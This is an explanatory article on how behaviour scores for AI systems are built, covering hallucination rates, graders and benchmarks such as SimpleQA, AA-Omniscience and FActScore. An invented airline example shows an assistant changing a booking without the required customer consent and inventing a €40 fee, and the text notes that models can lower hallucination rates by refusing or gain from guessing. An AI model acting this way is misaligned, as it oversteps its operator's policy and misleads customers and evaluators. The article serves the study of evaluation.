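# Scoring AI behaviour: how metrics for hallucination, change of meaning, prompt adherence, policy compliance and tool use are defined, combined and validated

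## What goes into a score for AI behaviour?

A behaviour score is a number that describes how an AI system acted, such as how often its answers were false, how closely it followed its instructions, or whether it used the right tools. Developers compute these scores to compare versions of a system, testers publish them in rankings, and buyers read them before choosing a product. Most of the systems scored are language models, which produce text, and agents, which are language models that can also call software tools such as a booking database.

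Two scores with the same name can measure very different things. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, charts two "hallucination rates". One is measured on document summaries and ranges from 1.8% to 5.4% across the 15 top-ranked models. The other is measured on 6,000 knowledge questions and ranges from 22% to 94% across 26 models. DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp has a rate of 5.3% on the summaries, and its close relative V3.2 has a rate of 82% on the questions. Stanford HAI warns that the two scales are not directly comparable.

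### The parts of a score

Four choices determine what a score measures: the unit to judge, the standard to judge it against, the grader, and the rule for combining the judgments into one number.

The unit scored can be a whole answer, a claim (a short statement that can be checked on its own), one instruction, one tool call, or a trajectory, which is the full sequence of an agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. If every summary contains ten claims and one of them is false, the error rate is 100% when counting summaries but 10% when counting claims. An agent can be scored on its trajectory or on the state of the world afterwards. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates this with a flight-booking agent. The agent may tell the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

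The standard can be a true answer, a document supplied to the system, a written rule, an expected action, or the system's own earlier behaviour. Someone usually has to write the standard in advance, and can make it too narrow. In one flight-booking test, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the user a better result than the test's writers had foreseen, but the test marked this as a failure.

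The rule for handling grading failures can halve a score. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, publishes testing software called Inspect. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* works through a run of four test items: one right answer, one wrong answer, one item on which the scoring code crashed, and one on which the grader's verdict was unreadable. Inspect leaves the last two out of the denominator because a grading model is part of the measuring instrument, and it reports an accuracy of 1/2. If the tested model's own answer is unreadable, Inspect counts it as wrong. OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation of a grading service that OpenAI is now retiring, describes a different rule, under which a crash in custom grading code or a non-numeric reply from a grading model counts as 0. Under that rule, the same four items give 1/4.

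Refusals raise the same problem. By default, Inspect scores a detected refusal as 0 and keeps it in the denominator. Vectara, a company that ranks models by how often their summaries contain hallucinations, leaves refusals out and separately publishes the share of articles each model summarised. Without that figure, a model could lower its hallucination rate unnoticed by refusing the difficult articles.

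### Precision, recall and F1

Many of the rules use three quantities from search engines and medical-style testing, where the task is to find the few items that matter among many. Suppose a grader reads 20 claims, 5 of which are false. It flags 6 as false, and 4 of those flags are right.

Precision is the share of flags that are right: 4/6, or 0.67. Recall is the share of false claims that the grader caught: 4/5, or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

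$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = 0.73$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs. A grader that flags all 20 claims has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.25. The ordinary average would overstate its performance at 0.63, while F1 is 0.40. Accuracy can also make a poor grader look good. A grader that never flags anything is right on 15 of the 20 claims, or 75%, but catches no false claims.

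F1 also depends on which class the tester treats as the target. When the target is the 15 true claims, the first grader's F1 rises from 0.73 to 0.90 on the same verdicts. It passed 14 claims, 13 of which were true, so its precision is 13/14 and its recall is 13/15.

The formula also works for other units. UK AISI's *Standard Scorers* includes an F1 over words for short answers. Precision is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference answer, and recall is the share of the reference answer's words that occur in the answer.

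### Three kinds of automatic grader

People can do the grading, and their verdicts are the usual yardstick for other graders. They are also slow and expensive, so testers automate.

Program checks are ordinary code. OpenAI's simplest one returns 1 if the output equals or contains a reference text, and 0 otherwise. Others count shared words or inspect a list of tool calls. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which tests agents on airline and shop tasks, compares the database at the end of a conversation with the one correct database and searches the agent's messages for required strings such as "54.04". Such checks are fast, cheap to run and give the same result every time, but they are literal. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce research results. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the reference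 answer was "96.124991…", and that some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. The model scored 95% after the bugs were fixed and the software around it was made less restrictive.

A trained classifier is a model, often a small one, that has learned a single grading task from labelled examples. Vectara's HHEM takes an article and a summary and returns a number between 0 and 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The openly released version has only 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025). Its training data included RAGTruth, a collection of model outputs with their hallucinations labelled, but Vectara keeps the details of the training confidential. Labelled examples are scarce, and another classifier, MiniCheck, learned from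 hallucinated examples that GPT-4 wrote. A tester can move a classifier's threshold but cannot explain a new rule to it, because it learned what counts as a hallucination from its training examples.

A judge model is a general-purpose language model that a tester gives written instructions for grading. One of OpenAI's sample instructions asks for 1 if the answer matches the reference exactly, 0.5 if the meaning is somewhat similar, and 0 otherwise. Judges can grade open-ended answers that string comparison can't, and testers can change the standard just by rewording the instructions. But a judge may give different verdicts on the same answer. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) deals with this by asking the judge several times and taking a majority vote, according to its *Evaluation Criteria* documentation. Judges also make mistakes, and Anthropic advises checking them against human experts,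 giving each criterion its own judge, and allowing "Unknown" as a verdict.

Some scores in actual use, taken apart in this way:

| Score | Source | Unit | Standard | Grader | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool trajectory | ADK | Tool calls in one turn | List of expected calls | Program | 1 or 0 per turn, then the average |
| Response match | ADK | Final reply | Reference reply | Program | Overlap of single words |
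| Rubric-based response quality | ADK | One criterion for one reply | Written criteria | Judge model | Majority vote per criterion, then the average |
| Hallucination check | ADK | Sentence | Instructions, user's message, tool results | Judge model | Share of sentences marked "supported" or "not applicable" |
| Hallucination rate | Vectara | Summary | Source article | Trained classifier | Share of summaries below 0.5, without refusals |
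| Task reward | Yao and colleagues | Whole conversation | Correct final database and required strings | Program | Two verdicts of 1 or 0, multiplied |

Each rubric in the table is a list of criteria, and the judge marks each criterion as met or not met. The last row multiplies two scores, so a failure on either makes the total 0.

### Factuality and faithfulness

A hallucination is a statement that is false or unsupported but presented as fact. This definition combines two standards, factuality and faithfulness. A statement is factual if it is true, and faithful if the documents or tool results given to the system support it.

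An answer that is faithful to its source is usually also correct, but it may not be if the source is out of date. Suppose a museum's leaflet gives the closing time as 6 pm, and the museum has since changed it to 5 pm. An assistant that is given the leaflet and answers "6 pm" is faithful but wrong. If it answers "5 pm" based on something in its training data, the answer is correct but counts as unfaithful because it contradicts the leaflet.

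The more common case is a true extra detail. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which add something the source does not contain. Its example of an extrinsic hallucination is an answer that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds when she completed the manuscript. The date may well be right, but it isn't in the source.

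Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, put the difference formally. Write $R$ for the reference, $c$ for a claim in an answer, and $R \models c$ for "the reference supports $c$". An answer fails on faithfulness if

$$R \not\models c \text{ for at least one claim } c$$

and it fails on factuality if

$$R \models \neg c, \text{ or } c \text{ is specific and untrue, for at least one claim } c.$$

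An absent detail is enough to fail the first test. The second requires a contradiction or a falsehood.

To measure how much this matters, they had a person label 900 answers to general-knowledge questions for factuality, 300 from each of three small models. Automatic graders labelled the same answers against short reference answers. On the 300 answers from Llama-3-8B, the judge model GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 110 as hallucinations and missed 1 real one when its instructions described faithfulness. When they described factuality, it wrongly flagged 20 and missed 13. The change in wording made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.7, whose false alarms fell from 27 to 17.

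A trained classifier that checked for support in the reference did worse. It flagged 288 of the 300 answers, including 133 of the 134 that the annotator considered hallucinated, for a recall of 99%, a precision of 46% and an F1 of 0.63. As a test of factuality, it was barely better than flagging every answer, which would have given an F1 of 0.62. It may still have detected missing support accurately, because the references were short and a true addition counts as unsupported. Faithfulness is often the right target for summaries, or for answers that are supposed to come from supplied documents, and Valjakka and colleagues do not object to it as such.

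Published scores do not always use these terms consistently. Vectara describes its ranking as a comparison of "factuality", but it measures faithfulness, because the prompt forbids the model to use its own knowledge and HHEM checks the summary against the article. Human annotators had labelled some unsupported but true additions "benign". Tamber and colleagues left summaries with those additions out of their test of graders, whereas an earlier evaluation on the same data had counted them as consistent with the source. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering test, uses "faithfulness hallucination" for an answer that misreads the question, and classes a wrong answer given with stated uncertainty as an error rather than a hallucination. Alansari and Luqman classify a disregarded instruction under faithfulness. It is clearer to call that a failure of prompt adherence, the degree to which an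 output follows its instructions, because a reply can ignore every instruction and still contain nothing false or unsupported.

### An invented example: moving a flight

One small case can be scored by all of these methods. It is invented, including the airline and the prices.

A customer asks an airline's assistant to move a flight to Tuesday and to say what the change costs. The airline, which is the assistant's operator, has given it four instructions for its replies: write under 60 words, write in English, state the fee, and end with the booking reference. Airline policy also requires the assistant to get an explicit yes from the customer before it changes a booking. The assistant has three tools, which look up a booking, look up the fee for a change, and change a booking. It should look up the booking and the fee, tell the customer the fee, and wait for a yes before making the change.

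What it does is look up the booking, skip the fee lookup, and change the flight to Tuesday without asking. Then it sends this reply:

> Thank you so much for getting in touch with us today. We have moved your flight to Tuesday. It leaves at 10:15, and your seat is 14C. The fee for this change is €40. If there is anything else at all that we can help you with, please do not hesitate to ask, and we will be very happy to assist. We wish you a very pleasant journey and look forward to welcoming you on board. Your booking reference is K7M2QX.

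The reply is in English, runs to 81 words and ends with the booking reference. It makes five checkable claims: the move to Tuesday, the departure time, the seat, the fee and the booking reference. The tool results support all of them except the €40 fee, which the assistant made up. The fee lookup would have returned the real fee, €65.

The customer would have accepted €65, so the booking ends up correct, in the same state as if the assistant had looked up the fee and asked first. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this kind of gap in their own tests, where an agent that processes a return without the customer's explicit confirmation breaks the shop's policy but can still earn the full reward.

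## How is a hallucination rate computed for short factual questions?

The airline assistant's €40 is a wrong answer to the question of what the change costs, which has exactly one right answer. Hallucinations are easiest to count on questions of this kind, because the grader only has to compare a short answer with a reference answer. Much of the disagreement between published rates arises because testers divide the number of wrong answers by different totals.

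*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, whose design later tests of this kind have followed. The testing company Artificial Analysis created a newer test, AA-Omniscience, and still updates it. Jackson, Keating and colleagues describe its design in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The higher of Stanford HAI's two ranges of hallucination rates comes from this test.

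### Writing the questions

People wrote SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. One trainer wrote a question with a single answer that would not change over time, and a second trainer answered it without seeing the first one's answer. OpenAI kept the question only if the two agreed. The writer also had to see at least one of four OpenAI models get it wrong. Some faulty questions survived all this. When a third trainer answered a random 1,000 of them, 2.8% turned out to have a real defect, such as an ambiguous wording or a second right answer. (John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was on show at the Pacific National Exhibition in two different years.)

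Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), a team at Google, found more problems with SimpleQA. It had 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded, and about a third of all answers were dates. Their cleaned-up set, *SimpleQA Verified*, has 1,000 questions. They tracked one model's score through the cleaning, which shows how much a score depends on the question set. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 56.5 to 58.4 when they replaced exact numerical answers with acceptable ranges, without changing the questions. It then fell to 55.6 when they dropped questions that all the leading models got right.

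An agent running on GPT-5 writes the questions for AA-Omniscience from authoritative academic and industry sources, then revises or discards the weak ones. The questions cover 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified because it tested memory of a web page rather than of the subject. Artificial Analysis also tried the questions on models from many companies to make sure the final set was hard. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5's phrasing may favour closely related models, and that the questions are all in English and rely heavily on sources from English-speaking countries.

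Both tests therefore consist of questions picked partly because models fail on them, so a 60% error rate on either one does not estimate how often a chatbot is wrong in ordinary use.

### From an answer to a verdict

In a standard SimpleQA run, the model gets only the question. AA-Omniscience adds an instruction to give just the answer, or to say so if the model doesn't know it or needs more context or tools, because that is better than a wrong answer. The model has no search tool or documents, so the test covers only what it can recall from training.

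A judge model then compares the answer with the reference and gives one of four verdicts. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place, and the reference is 24.8.

| Verdict | Symbol | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | $c$ | "24.8" |
| Partially correct | $p$ | "25" |
| Incorrect | $i$ | "28.0" |
| Not attempted | $a$ | A statement that the model isn't certain of the value without a source |

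SimpleQA uses the same verdicts except for the partial one. Its grader does well on ordinary cases. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers and disagreed with two verdicts.

The two tests grade some borderline answers differently. One example in AA-Omniscience's grading instructions is an admission of not knowing who proposed a thought experiment, followed by the suggestion that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. This counts as not attempted. Under SimpleQA's instructions, an answer with several candidates is incorrect if some are wrong, even if it is hedged, so the same reply would probably be marked incorrect. The AA-Omniscience instructions are also not fully consistent about numbers. They accept "100.2 million" for a reference answer of 100 million, but count "28.1 million" as only partially correct for a reference answer of 28.

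Haas and colleagues looked for hard-to-grade answers by running SimpleQA's grader ten times on the same answers and reading those whose grades varied most. One question asked how many years a character in the television series *Severance* had worked in his department. The reference answer was 7, and the model replied that the series gives no precise number. The grader could treat this reply as an abstention or as a false claim about the series, which would count as an error.

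An answer can also be marked "incorrect" without being a hallucination. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that exact matching can reject a valid answer because it is missing from the list of accepted answers. SimpleQA counts openly hedged wrong answers together with confident ones, although a hedged answer is not "presented as fact".

### One set of verdicts, several rates

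AA-Omniscience reports three main figures. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, $c/(c+p+i+a)$. The second, which Artificial Analysis first called the Omniscience Index and now calls the net score, subtracts the wrong answers from the right ones:

$$\text{net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

It runs from −100 to 100, and 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. Abstentions and partial answers neither add nor subtract. The third figure is the hallucination rate:

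$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

This denominator excludes correct answers, so the rate is a share of the questions that the model did not answer correctly. A hallucination rate of 80% means that the model gave a wrong answer to 80% of those questions and abstained or came close on the rest, not that 80% of all its answers are false.

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions, with no partial answers. Model A gets 60 right and 30 wrong and abstains on 10. Model B gets 20 right and 20 wrong and abstains on 60.

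| | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors over all questions | 30% | 20% | B |
| Errors over attempts, $i/(c+p+i)$ | 33% | 50% | A |
| Errors over non-correct responses, $i/(p+i+a)$ | 75% | 25% | B |
| Net score | 30 | 0 | A |

Any of the first three rows could reasonably be called a "hallucination rate". Someone deciding whether to trust an answer they have been given needs the second row, where A is clearly better. The third row measures how a model behaves when it lacks the answer, and B is better there.

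The same reversal occurs in real results. On SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4o got 38.2% of questions right and 60.8% wrong, and left 1.0% unanswered. Claude 3 Haiku got 5.1% right and 19.6% wrong, and left 75.3% unanswered. Under AA-Omniscience's formula, GPT-4o's hallucination rate would be 98% and Haiku's would be 21%. But when Haiku answered, it was wrong 79% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4o.

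Because the rate leaves out correct answers, it can also rise when a model improves. Suppose model A learns the answers to the 10 questions on which it abstained. It now has 70 right and 30 wrong. Its hallucination rate goes up from 75% to 100%, even though it makes the same errors as before and is more useful.

The airline assistant is a small example of this. If a tester turned the five claims in its reply into five short questions, it would get four right and one, the fee, wrong. Its errors over attempts would be 20% and its net score 60. Its hallucination rate would be 100%, because the fee is the only thing it got wrong and it made up an answer. (AA-Omniscience itself could not include this case, because the facts come from tools.) None of these numbers would reflect the fact that the assistant changed the booking without asking.

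### When a guess pays

A scoring rule also determines how sure a model should be before it answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $t$ points, and an abstention earns 0. If the model has probability $q$ of being right, answering earns on average

$$q \cdot 1 - (1-q) \cdot t$$

This is greater than 0, the score for abstaining, exactly when

$$q > \frac{t}{1+t}$$

With no penalty for errors ($t=0$), any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. A penalty of 1, as in the net score, puts the threshold for guessing at 50%, a penalty of 3 puts it at 75%, and a penalty of 9 puts it at 90%. The right penalty depends on how much harm an error does in use. For example, a made-up elevator capacity is worse than a made-up acronym.

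The other scores have thresholds as well, though nobody writes them on the test. SimpleQA's single-number score is an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempts that are correct. With $n$ for unanswered questions it simplifies to

$$F = \frac{2c}{2c+2i+n}$$

Wei and colleagues, crediting a remark by the OpenAI researcher Adam Kalai, show that a guess with better than even odds always raises $F$. The break-even point is lower, at about half the current F-score, because an attempt adds 2 to the denominator whether it succeeds or fails, while an abstention adds 1. A model with an F-score of 30% therefore gains from guessing whenever it is more than about 15% sure.

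The same kind of calculation works for the remaining rates:

| Score | Answering improves the expected score if confidence is above |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0% |
| SimpleQA's F-score | About half the current F-score |
| Net score | 50% |
| Errors over attempts | The share of current attempts that are right |
| Errors over non-correct responses | No threshold: answering never helps |

The last row follows from the formula because a wrong answer adds an error and a right answer removes a question from the denominator. Even a right answer therefore raises the rate if the model has made any errors elsewhere. A developer who cared only about AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate would build a model that never answers, while focusing only on accuracy would lead to one that never abstains. Artificial Analysis publishes both measures and includes them as separate components of its larger composite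 index.

### Do accuracy tests teach models to guess?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025), written by three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, makes a two-part argument that the first row of that table explains much of why hallucinations persist.

The first is about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. A model that can generate only valid statements could also tell valid statements from invalid ones, so generating them is at least as hard as classifying them. Kalai and colleagues prove that, roughly, a pretrained model's rate of false output is at least twice its error rate on that classification task. A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but birthdays have no pattern to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to get at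 least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every document it learned from was accurate.

The second part is about why later training, which is supposed to remove such errors, leaves so many. Developers use results on well-known tests to choose between models and training methods. Most of these tests give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model's confidence. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful reply may get 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply containing hallucinations may get 5 or 6.

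Their main illustration compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, with figures from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper. The two right-hand columns are calculated from the same figures using AA-Omniscience's formulas.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% | −51 |
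| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% | −4 |

On accuracy the older o4-mini wins by two points, with almost three times as many errors.

Kalai and colleagues reran the two models for a later version of the paper, published in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They again found o4-mini more accurate, at 20.6% against 16.0% for GPT-5-mini. They then added an instruction to make a best guess, since only correct answers would earn credit. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, and o4-mini's was 20.2%. The original gap therefore came from GPT-5-mini's abstentions rather than a lesser ability to answer the questions.

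They propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an open rubric, and doing this in the main tests instead of adding more specialised hallucination tests. They tried it on four models with a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice, checks whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Each cell below gives the average score without the safeguard and then with it.

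| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer looking at accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four models, while one looking at either of the other columns would adopt it. In the middle column, the penalty alone is enough to favour the safeguard, even though the models aren't told about the penalty. Models adapt when they are told the rule. Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 without the safeguard. But they don't adapt enough. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question.

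The experiment shows that accuracy scores favour guessing, but not whether those scores made today's models guess. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues do not settle this question. They name two causes, missing knowledge and the reward for answering anyway, but do not separate them empirically. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gives some evidence about the incentive. It rewarded models for abstaining during training, and moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This makes it plausible that a reward for answering anyway encourages guessing, though it does not show how much of the guessing in commercial models came from such a reward.

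*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the diagnosis altogether and argues that hallucination comes from the architecture. A language model has no mechanism for detecting that it lacks grounds for a statement, so it can't tell when to abstain, and "I don't know" is just another learned pattern of words. On this view, better tests might change behaviour slightly but could not solve the problem.

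The strong form of this claim fits the data badly. In the rerun on SimpleQA, 22% of GPT-5-mini's answers were right when it was told to guess and 43% when it was free to abstain, so it must have abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. Wei and colleagues had also found that models were right more often when they stated higher confidence and when they gave the same answer more often over 100 attempts. These signals are imperfect, since the models consistently overstated their confidence. They may come from learned patterns, as the rebuttal holds, but abstention is still useful if those patterns track the model's errors.

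*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) raises a more practical objection. It argues that eliminating errors also means losing useful answers, and that many claimed reductions in hallucination only move a model along the existing trade-off by making it refuse more often. It proposes publishing the whole curve, showing how many useful answers a model gives up to reach each error rate. A real improvement would shift the curve. This seems right, and a single penalty can't replace the curve, because two models may swap ranks when the penalty changes. Kalai and colleagues' idea of testing at several stated penalties comes close to publishing the curve. They also admit that people seldom state a confidence threshold when they question a chatbot, so a model could do well on open rubrics and still misjudge the stakes in ordinary use.

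### What AA-Omniscience has found

When AA-Omniscience launched in November 2025, only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39% each, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. This means Grok 4 gave wrong answers to about 39% of all questions and GPT-5 to about 49%.

Jackson and colleagues singled out Claude 4.5 Haiku as a less knowledgeable but more reliable model, with 16% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 26%. Haiku was reliable only in the sense that it often abstained, since it still gave more wrong answers than right ones. A rate of 26% on the 84% of questions it didn't get right means that it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly.

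Jackson and colleagues report a weakness in the metric: so many models scored below zero that one that abstained on every question would have ranked 4th of the 36. No real model came close to doing this, since each attempted at least 42% of the questions. They suggest that a future version could halve the penalty, which would lower the guessing threshold from 50% to 33%. A model that always abstained would still score 0, but more models would score above it.

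The hallucination rate on its own is more vulnerable to this problem. On a later leaderboard for the same version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the lowest rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has about one billion parameters. The next lowest was 12%. A model that small can recall few specialist facts, so it almost certainly got its 1% by declining nearly everything it could not answer. That may be good behaviour in a component that passes difficult questions to a search tool, but it doesn't mean the model will answer many questions itself.

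The larger models had meanwhile improved. GPT-6 Astra led that leaderboard with a net score of 44, compared with a top score of 4.8 when the leaderboard launched.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the *AA-Omniscience* question set with version 1.1. The leaders on v1.1 that autumn were Gemini 4 Carbon with a net score of 54, Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Carbon with 11%.

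The three figures are linked, so the missing ones can be estimated. Fable 5.1's 68% accuracy and net score of 46 imply that it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, for a hallucination rate of roughly 69%. Carbon's figures imply about 59% right and 5% wrong. Carbon was therefore about nine points less accurate than Fable 5.1 but made less than a quarter as many errors. Under a penalty of 1, the drop in errors outweighs the lost accuracy, though Carbon would look worse if judged on accuracy alone.

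These scores can't be compared with those from version 1. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that version 1.1 has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. Artificial Analysis removed the saturated questions, which no longer distinguished between models, and 600 that it had already published, then added new questions and corrected others. The grader is now GPT-5.6 Luna instead of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the launch paper used.

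Suppose 30 of Model A's 60 correct answers in the earlier example were to easy, saturated questions. Removing those questions leaves 30 right answers, 30 wrong answers and 10 abstentions. Accuracy falls from 60% to 43% and the net score from 30 to 0, although the model has not changed. The hallucination rate stays at 75% because its formula doesn't include correct answers. In practice, the new questions and the new grader can change the hallucination rate too.

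Most models scored lower on version 1.1, which Artificial Analysis attributes to the questions rather than the models. For the same reason, Fable 5.1's rise from 43 to 46 is not evidence that the model improved.

Artificial Analysis keeps most of its questions private because developers could train on published ones, deliberately or by accident, which would inflate their models' scores. Comparing scores on the public and private questions can help detect this. Across 86 models at the launch of version 1.1, net scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.991, and public scores were on average 0.2 points lower. The public questions are therefore a good substitute for anyone who wants to run the test independently. The result is weaker evidence against leakage, because developers had hardly had time to train on the new public questions at launch. If public scores later rose above private ones,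 that could be a sign of leakage.

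## How are hallucinations counted in long answers and summaries?

Long answers usually mix true and false statements, often within one sentence. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found that 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's short biographies mixed the two. A single verdict on the whole answer would hide this, so they split each answer into claims, checked each one, and reported the share that the evidence supported. Most later scores for long answers are variations on this method.

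### Splitting and checking

Tran, Mai and Le (2026), in *CREDENCE*, use the example of a sentence that dates Einstein's theory of special relativity to 1905 and his Nobel Prize to 1921. A tester could score it in six steps:

1. Split the text. A language model turns the sentence into two claims, one about the theory and one about the prize.
2. Make each claim understandable alone. The second claim may come out as "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921", which nobody can check without knowing who "he" is. The model puts the name back.
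3. Drop what can't be checked, such as opinions, advice and pleasantries.
4. Find evidence in an encyclopaedia, through a web search, or in a document that the system was given.
5. Give a verdict. A judge model reads the claim next to the evidence and marks it as supported or not.
6. Average the verdicts.

The original FActScore did not include steps 2 and 3. For an answer $y$ with a list of claims $A_y$ and a knowledge source $C$, it is

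$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[C \text{ supports } a]$$

and the score of a model $M$ is the average over all the prompts $x$ that it answers:

$$\text{FActScore}(M) = \mathbb{E}_x\,[\,f(M_x) \mid M_x \text{ responds}\,]$$

The formula rests on three assumptions: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because these fit the assumptions fairly well. Even there, two careful graders could disagree about the claim above, because Einstein won the 1921 prize but received it in 1922.

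### The human study behind FActScore

Min and colleagues asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search-based PerplexityAI for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. Human annotators corrected a machine-made list of the claims in each biography. Other annotators then marked each claim as supported, not supported, or irrelevant to the request. When two annotators labelled the same biography, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the claims, depending on the system.

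The last column below, calculated from their label counts, shows what the score would be if irrelevant claims were left out instead of counted against the system.

| System | Claims per biography | Declined to answer | FActScore | Without irrelevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 26.3 | 0.5% | 42.5% | 49.5% |
| ChatGPT | 34.7 | 14.2% | 58.3% | 64.5% |
| PerplexityAI | 40.8 | 9.3% | 71.5% | 85.4% |

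PerplexityAI's factuality score rises the most, from 71% to 85%, when irrelevant statements don't count as factual errors, because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person. Scores also depended heavily on how well known the subject of the biography was. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure.

Checking one biography by hand cost about $4, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. They report that its score differs from the human one by less than 2 points, but only when the best variant is chosen for each system. The variant that combined a small Llama model with a check on how predictable the claim's words were was off by 1.4 points on InstructGPT and 0.4 on ChatGPT, but by 9.9 on PerplexityAI. The variant with ChatGPT as the judge was off by 0.8 on PerplexityAI, but by 5.1 on InstructGPT and 6.8 on ChatGPT.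 Someone testing a new model doesn't know in advance which variant will be accurate. Min and colleagues advise running both.

Their error figure also compares totals, so a wrongly accepted claim can cancel out a wrongly rejected one. ChatGPT judged individual claims more accurately, but most of its mistakes were accepting claims it should have rejected. The Llama variant made more mistakes, but its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections happened to balance.

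Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, rebuilt the method with freely available models, using Olmo to split the text and Gemma to check the claims. On the same set of GPT-4 biographies, the two original variants gave scores of 73.1% and 59.9%, and theirs gave 50.1%. Across ten models, the new scores correlated with those from each original variant at above 0.99 and ranked the models in almost the same order (ChatGPT scored half a point above GPT-4 under one of the original variants). FActScore is therefore much better for ranking models than for estimating what share of a model's statements are true.

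### What "unsupported" means

Graders disagree partly because they treat missing evidence differently. FActScore looks for support on a single Wikipedia page. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that correctly names the director of *The Devil's Advocate*. Flaherty's page doesn't mention the director, so FActScore counts the claim as an error, although the film's page would confirm it.

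SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, 2024) replaced the single page with Google searches, five per claim by default. It also rewrites claims so that they make sense on their own. Zhao and colleagues compared FActScore and SAFE with people who could search the whole internet, using 786 claims from biographies. FActScore agreed with the majority of the annotators on 70% of the claims and SAFE on 84%, but SAFE took almost 29 minutes and cost $0.49 per answer. Their own method, BAFE, searches Wikipedia first and runs one Google search only if that fails. It agreed with the annotators on 89% of the claims and took a quarter of the time SAFE did. They suspect that SAFE's extra searches mostly return duplicates and noise.

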